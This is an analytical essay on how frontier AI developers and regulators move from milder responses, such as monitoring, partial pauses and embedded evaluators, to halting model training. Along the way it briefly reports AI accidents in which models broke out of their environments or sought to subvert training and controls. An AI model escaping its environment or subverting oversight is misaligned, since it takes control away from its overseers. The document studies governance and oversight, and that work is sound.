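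The delay is best treated as Anthropic's choice rather than a requirement of its policy. It came 20 days after Anthropic declared that it had crossed its automated research threshold, and both the delay and the declaration concern models that the company had not yet released. But the policy promises a delay at that threshold mainly if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Amodei's remark about rivals being a few months apart suggests that he didn't think this condition applied. His explanation also refers to a higher standard that Anthropic set for itself.

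Amodei (2026) continued to reject a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". This is a kind of promise, but its condition is much harder to meet than a capability threshold, because Anthropic would have to conclude that it couldn't build AI safely at all, not just that it lacked the safeguards for one model.

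Dearnaley's defence of this position supposes that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if the more careful company builds it quickly, and only 60% if a less careful one does. The careful company then makes things worse by dropping out alone. This conclusion follows from those odds, but every company can apply the same reasoning to itself, and if two developers each believe that they are the careful one, neither stops. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related complaint that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, even if it also encourages them to be safer.

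### Thresholds, accidents and choices

The table separates the stops by what seems to have caused them.

| When | Developer | What stopped | Main cause | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From July | OpenAI | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research | Accident | Resumed piece by piece |
| Before 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Accident, though OpenAI also cited Astra | After two weeks |
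| August | OpenAI | A large reinforcement learning run | Accident and threshold | Restarted on 28 August |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Astra work that fell short on security, and Astra's release | Threshold | As work met the requirements; cleared for release on 1 September |
| Disclosed by 1 September | Anthropic | Some training, and new product features | Accident | Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria |
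| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its latest models | Accident | Resumed by 23 October |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | Choice | Pretraining to start in January at the earliest |

Only the restrictions on Astra clearly came from a threshold finding, and they were among the narrower stops. An accident probably prompts a broader response because it leaves little to argue about. Staff can debate for months whether a test score means a model could break out of its environment, but not after it has done so. An accident also gives the developer something definite to repair, so managers can see how a pause would end. By contrast, Karnofsky expected a pause at Anthropic's higher thresholds to last for years, with no clear way to resume.

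Developers can hide some accidents, though. The companies affected by Anthropic's tests would not have known without its warning, and OpenAI's September accident happened inside its own training systems. Both developers disclosed these accidents despite some embarrassment and cost. This suggests that they will sometimes report bad news when they expect a pause of weeks, as the honest-declaration view predicts. But they were also under close public scrutiny after Hugging Face, and a leak would have looked much worse than a disclosure.

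The chance *q* covers only halts that follow a threshold declaration, so it also excludes the stops that came from accidents and choices. A developer could have a *q* of zero and still stop work often. If most future pauses begin with accidents or choices, the wording of the response at each threshold will matter less than both sides assume, and the quality of monitoring will matter more.

### The case that milder responses replaced a halt

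On the off-ramp view, a promise to halt should have mattered in August 2026. OpenAI had made the plainest such promise of any leading developer, and the first model to test it was also one of the company's most valuable. OpenAI then chose a partial pause, which its framework didn't list as an option at the Critical level, restarted the large run within three weeks, released the model and began rewriting the rules. Before the end of September, the security work that had justified restarting proved inadequate.

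Anthropic's delay also fits this account. Under version 2.2 of its policy, crossing a comparable threshold without the required security would probably have meant pausing until the security met the standard. In November the company instead chose a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the same two things, the protection of its weights and the alignment of its models. The delay is tied to a date, and Amodei alone seems to decide whether progress by then is satisfactory. On 1 September, Axios had already written of the two companies' summer measures that "neither is stopping", and had called "pacing" the more anodyne term.

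This account relies on a weak assumption, that the companies would otherwise have halted. OpenAI's clause let it resume as soon as it had specified safeguards, so even a strict reading would have required a halt of less than four weeks. Its two-week pause and the longer hold on its largest run already achieved part of what that halt would have. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment nine months before its delay, and several people who wanted the company to pause had never expected it to keep that promise. If the alternative was to carry on, the six-week delay was a gain.

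Events also went against the idea that half-measures relieve the pressure to stop. Adler responded to the first pauses by asking for more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction but argued that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. He also thinks a pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. Nolan described criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community as mounting. The critics who most wanted a halt clearly kept up the pressure, though the essay may have reassured less committed politicians, employees or investors.

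### The case that milder responses made a stop easier

OpenAI's speed in August is some evidence for the honest-declaration view. After a few days of preliminary tests, it reached a conclusion about the most serious level in its framework and made it public within a day. It could easily have kept quiet until it had run more tests. Because it could respond by pausing only the insecure work, it could admit its doubts without giving up a valuable model. Less than four weeks later, it confirmed the finding.

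Later events seem to support this view even more strongly. In the cost model, honest declarations can produce more halts only if a milder response reveals new information that leads the developer to do something more drastic. OpenAI added monitoring in August. In September the monitoring caught an accident within minutes, which led the company to stop nearly all work on its latest models.

The August finding on Astra probably doesn't explain how OpenAI caught the September accident. The finding added monitoring for every use of that model with tools, but OpenAI already required monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models as capable as Sol or better. The accident happened in a training environment, so monitoring under that broader requirement probably caught it. OpenAI had introduced the requirement as part of its response to rapidly growing risks in general, in large part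 because of the Hugging Face accident. It might well have installed the same monitoring without declaring anything about Astra.

The only response OpenAI's document listed at Critical was a halt. The honest-declaration view predicts that this should have discouraged the company from declaring, yet it declared anyway. The view could still be right if OpenAI's leaders already knew they could respond with something milder, because a developer's honesty is affected by the response it expects to make, whatever the document says. That is plausible, given how loosely the clause is worded, but outsiders can't observe what the leaders expected. The declaration gives the view little support, since the view could explain it whether the document listed only a halt or milder responses as well.

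OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to the menu for declaring Astra Critical. The rating shows customers that Astra is exceptionally good at finding and fixing security flaws, a service OpenAI intended to sell to defenders. And after Hugging Face, OpenAI would have found it very hard to explain a second accident involving a model it had privately suspected of being Critical. In the cost model, the Hugging Face accident raised *D*, the expected penalty for silence, and a developer with a large enough *D* will declare even when a halt is the only response available.

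## What makes an intermediate response lead on to a halt

A developer that has responded to a threshold finding with monitoring or a partial pause will halt later only if something changes how it weighs its options. Nuclear strategists and scholars of business regulation have studied how a small step leads to a larger one, and their work suggests what a safety framework would need for an intermediate response to lead to a halt.

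### Threats too large to believe

In January 1954, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would deter aggression mainly through its capacity for massive retaliation. This policy resembled a halt-only menu because, if the Soviet Union seized a small piece of territory, the United States could either start a nuclear war or do very little. Critics thought Soviet leaders would expect it to do very little.

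The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why a smaller threat can be more convincing. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war may still take a step that carries some risk of one. The American garrison in West Berlin couldn't have held the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed its soldiers, and the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war after that. Keeping this small force there was useful because it made a larger American response to an attack more likely.

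An intermediate response could lead to a halt if the developer ties it to a condition for halting. For example, a developer that restricts access to a model might announce on the same day which test result would make it stop training. Without some link of this kind, the restriction doesn't make a halt more likely.

The Kennedy administration replaced massive retaliation with flexible response, and NATO adopted its own version in 1967. The allies would meet an attack at its own level, escalate deliberately if that failed, and keep general nuclear war as the last resort. Some European governments distrusted the middle options because they feared that if the United States could fight a long conventional war in Europe, it might never risk its own cities by using nuclear weapons. This fear resembles the off-ramp view, and the Americans replied much as Karnofsky does, that few people believed the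 all-or-nothing threat anyway. Neither view was tested, because the Soviet Union never attacked NATO.

Herman Kahn, a former RAND Corporation strategist, set out the middle options in detail in *On Escalation* (1965). His ladder had 44 steps, from a crisis that is mostly for show to an uncontrolled nuclear war. Six thresholds, including the first use of nuclear weapons and the first attack on cities, divided the steps into groups. Both sides would notice when either crossed a threshold, so the thresholds were also obvious places to stop. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is probably the line between pausing some work and stopping all of it. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has crossed a conspicuous line, but such a line also gives the developer an obvious place to stop short of a full halt.

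Schelling also described how small steps can wear a rule away. A parent tells a child not to go in the water, so the child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little. No single step seems to deserve the punishment, and before long the parent is calling to the child not to swim out of sight. Painter's worry about frog-boiling is the same, except that each step is a slightly more capable model.

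### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite applied similar reasoning to companies in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator with only one drastic sanction, such as revoking a licence, rarely dares to use it, and companies know this. They proposed a pyramid of responses instead. The regulator starts at the wide base, with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspends or revokes the licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates.

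On this theory, most cases end near the base of the pyramid because escalation to the top is possible. A company listens to a polite request when it knows what could follow, so a framework that has only the lower steps is not a pyramid in this sense. The pyramid therefore supports both the honest-declaration view's case for milder responses and thezvi's case for keeping a halt behind them.

Regulators do sometimes escalate. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied how the US authorities enforce air pollution rules. Plants with serious or repeated violations can become "high priority violators", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. They estimated that if regulators stopped escalating but kept fines constant overall, pollution damage would rise by 164%. The figure comes from a model of how plants decide to invest in cleaner equipment, not from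 an experiment. The study is good evidence that escalating through the middle of a pyramid works, but not that regulators often reach the top, because a large fine is still far from closing a plant.

### A ladder without an opponent

In all these theories, one party escalates to change another's behavior. NATO would have escalated because the Soviet Union kept advancing, and a regulator escalates because a company keeps breaking the rules. A developer following its own framework has no such opponent. It bears the burden of every step itself, its rivals give it reasons not to escalate, and it can remove the most severe step whenever it likes, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

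An accident is the closest thing to an opponent's move. In the summer and autumn of 2026, accidents led to broader stops than threshold findings did. But a framework under which developers halt only after an accident defeats much of the purpose of having thresholds.

Schelling later studied people who, like the developer, have to restrain themselves. *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984) lists tactics that smokers, dieters and others use. They hand authority to someone else, arrange penalties for giving in, and set clear rules, because people bargain with themselves over vague limits. The comparison is imperfect, since a smoker usually wants to quit, while a company may not want to halt. Still, these tactics resemble four conditions that would make a developer more likely to move from an intermediate response to a halt: a stated test of whether that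 response worked, a deadline after which a halt is the default, a finding made by someone else, and a penalty for not escalating.

### A test that the response can fail

A developer that never checks whether its intermediate response works has no new reason to halt. But a test alone may not be enough. Suppose a developer with an *H* of 90 thought its safeguards removed 70% of the harm, and a test shows that they remove only 30%. Keeping them means a loss of 83 (20 for the response and 63 in remaining harm), while halting still means a loss of 100. The developer therefore keeps the safeguards and does not halt, even though they have failed badly. To prevent this, the framework has to state in advance what score counts as failure and what the developer must do in that case.

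The rule that comes closest to this is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which elaborates the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of the most capable models. A developer that signs it may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again before proceeding. The intermediate response therefore leads to another test, and a developer that fails it must repeat these steps instead of proceeding.

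The weakness is that the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt could set lenient criteria, although it would have to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

The conditions for ending Anthropic's recent measures are looser. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026) of Amodei's November proposals, the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve, but that condition doesn't specify by how much. The desired end point for the delay to pretraining is vaguer still, since it requires only that the company be satisfied with its progress.

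### A date after which stopping is the default

Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* that a demand for action needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can keep putting off compliance. The EPA's notices of intent, which set no date for the next step, support his argument.

A deadline matters most when it determines what happens if nobody makes a decision. Anthropic has adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported that Amodei may lengthen the period over time. For now, the restriction ends automatically unless someone at Anthropic acts to prolong it, and the research can then begin without anyone having to show that the model is safe.

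Amodei wants the law to set a longer restriction period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The agency, not the company, would decide whether to extend it, but the restriction would still end unless the agency acted.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day version is close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic is six more model generations away from losing control of its AI, so the waits would add only 84 days in total. He wants Anthropic to stop on its own whatever its competitors do. His arithmetic counts only the delay, and a wait could matter more than that if evaluators found something alarming during the 14 days, but only if the finding could keep the restriction in place.

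Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alerts, by contrast, work should pause unless staff can show that the alert is false. A similar rule for a whole model might give a developer 90 days after a declaration to show that its safeguards work, and require a halt if it could not. None of the four frameworks described earlier contained such a deadline.

Regular reviews are a weaker substitute. In the earlier example with 80 declarations, more than 25% had to end in a halt for the fuller menu to produce more halts. If a developer reviewed each intermediate response every three months, and took a fresh look each time, a 7% chance of halting at each review would be just enough to reach 25% within a year. In practice, the same people would probably accept the same arguments each time, so later reviews would add less. Anthropic's Risk Reports could serve as reviews, but they have no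 default. As Williams and Freund point out, the company can report unacceptably high risk and still proceed.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with that access could judge whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the intermediate response had worked.

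So far, Anthropic's programme goes further. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that METR would get employee-like access and publish its own risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

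OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded the programme did not meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

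Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which the nonprofit's staff examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. A decision to halt training usually concerns an internal model like this, as Astra was in August. Transluce's full findings go to the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, so a worrying result about an unreleased model would reach people who could act on it, but not the public.

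Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer and broader assignment, with a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own training or controls. It covers training and internal use as well as finished models. Apollo had argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), saying that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face accident, which arose much earlier in development. An outsider who first sees a model just before release can delay the release, but by then it is too late to halt the training.

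None of these evaluators can order a halt. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, rejected the comparison in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and can close it in extreme cases. Hill said evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the AI company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. She conceded that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and often face criticism for growing too close to the banks.

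Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for several developers, agreed that evaluators have no veto but thought they could still force a company to make an informed decision before release. That modest power may be enough to prompt a company to declare that a threshold has been crossed. METR published its assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic five days before the company declared that its automated research threshold had been crossed. But Anthropic had already warned that this might happen soon, and it could review METR's text before publication, so it is hard to tell whether the evaluators caused the declaration or reached the same view at the same time.

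An outside finding puts pressure on a developer only if people can read it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it "plausible" in the private version of its August risk report that AI had already doubled the pace of the company's research, but sounded more certain in the public version that it hadn't. If a halt had depended on that figure, outsiders would have needed the private version to check it.

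### A cost for staying put

A developer that prefers an intermediate response may need a large added penalty before it will halt instead. With an *H* of 90 and an *r* of 0.7, the response costs 47 and a halt costs 100, so the penalty for continuing with the response would have to exceed 53. The penalty has to be comparable to the cost of a halt.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, falls far short of ensuring that an intermediate response leads to a halt. It requires large developers to publish frameworks, follow them and report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to stop anything. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the cost of halting a frontier model. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that had promised to halt by a certain date could therefore drop the promise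 shortly beforehand.

New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act applies from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

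The EU's penalties are much larger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of turnover is about 11 days' sales, which could outweigh the cost of a brief halt, but probably not one of several months. The Commission can also ask for information, test a model, demand safeguards, and finally restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. These powers form a complete enforcement pyramid, although the most severe ones affect sales in Europe more than training elsewhere. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so there is little record of how far it will escalate.

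Lawsuits are another possible cost. Amodei wrote that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agreed, but doubted that liability could be enough by itself. In the cost model, liability raises *H*, the harm that the developer counts. Liability works best for harms that victims can trace to one company, and poorly for a catastrophe so large that the company couldn't pay.

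Penalizing a developer for staying at an intermediate step also has a drawback, because the developer can escape the penalty by moving in either direction. A company that pays a daily penalty while its model has a threshold designation can end the payments by halting, but also by deciding that the model was below the threshold after all. Someone other than the developer therefore has to control any move to a lower step.

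### Amodei's proposal for a power to block training

In June 2026, Amodei first proposed giving the government the power to stop models. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares this to aviation safety. An outside body would test each frontier model, and the government could block or reverse its release if the risks were unacceptable. The power would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up any of these. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism.

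In November he extended the power to training and internal use. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists the proposal's main elements: developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model, and embedded evaluators would be compulsory. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the final principle as including "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match.

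This would restore something like the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February. Unlike that commitment, it would bind competitors too, which removes the reason Anthropic gave for dropping it, and someone other than the developer would make the finding. The proposal is an outline rather than a bill, and much depends on the definition of "corresponding" improvements.

An earlier draft from Anthropic suggests how demanding the line might be. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential version that Politico obtained in October. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Although these thresholds are numerical, someone would have to predict the harm before it happened, and that prediction would often fall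 in Karnofsky's grey zone.

The table compares the rules with the four conditions.

| Rule | Test of the response | Default if nobody acts | Who makes the finding | Cost of staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risks must be acceptable, by the developer's own criteria | Not proceeding, but no deadline | Developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
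| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework contains | Carrying on | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Whatever the developer's framework contains | Carrying on | Developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Embedded evaluators | Varies with the agreement | Carrying on | Evaluators advise, developer decides | Bad publicity |
| Amodei's November proposal | Safety and security must keep up with capability | Waiting period ends unless extended; blocks need a decision | Government or licensed testers inform a government decision | A blocked release or training run |

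Only the EU Code makes not proceeding the default, and only Amodei's proposal clearly takes the decision away from the developer. A law that combined the two would come much closer to meeting all four conditions than anything now in force. Its prospects in the United States are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that passed.

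### Whether strict defaults discourage declarations

If a declaration sets a deadline for a halt, the developer has a reason not to declare, which is the problem that milder responses were supposed to solve. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 is a discouraging example. It requires a president who sends troops into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours, and generally to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have since sent Congress more than 100 reports, but only one, Gerald Ford's on the seizure of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, cited the provision that triggers the 60-day deadline, and by then the fighting was over. When the Libyan air campaign passed 60 days in 2011, the Obama administration argued that American operations there did not amount to "hostilities", so the deadline did not apply.

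The cost model suggests that the effect depends on how likely the halt is. The developer with an *H* of 50 loses 80 if it stays silent. If it declares and keeps its intermediate response, it loses 35. If the response later fails and the default halt applies, it loses 120, which is 20 for the response and 100 for the halt. The developer therefore declares as long as it thinks the chance of the halt is below about 53%. The fuller menu needed a 25% chance to produce more halts, so with these numbers a default can be strict enough to do that without making the developer stay silent.

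That range depends on the penalty for silence. If *D* falls from 30 to 5, the developer declares only when the chance of a halt is below about 24%, and the range vanishes. A strict default therefore works only if a developer that stays silent runs a real risk of exposure. Embedded evaluators could create that risk even without a veto, since a company would find it hard to stay silent about a crossing that six outsiders in its offices had noticed.

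A short default halt would also help. If it added only 50 to the developer's costs, the developer would declare at any chance below 40%, even with a *D* of 5. A halt of a few weeks, followed by a new test, might keep the added costs that low. The developer would have to pass the test before resuming, because a halt that always ended after a few weeks would just be another intermediate response.

Lawmakers could also make the deadline run automatically, without a declaration. Congress tried this in the 1973 War Powers Resolution, whose 60-day limit runs from the date a report is due, whether or not the president has sent one. The attempt failed largely because nobody outside the executive branch enforced it, and courts have mostly declined to hear the cases. Amodei's proposal would tie risk assessments to the start of training, which is much harder to dispute than whether a model has crossed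 a capability threshold. If training could continue past a fixed date only after licensed testers had approved the safeguards, the developer would gain nothing by keeping quiet about what its model could do.

The developer could still underreport to the testers or choose test conditions that make the model look weak. Testers might also hesitate to order a full halt on ambiguous evidence. It would help if they could first impose a short extension or a partial pause, provided that a stricter order replaces each milder one when it expires, unless the developer shows that the risk has fallen.
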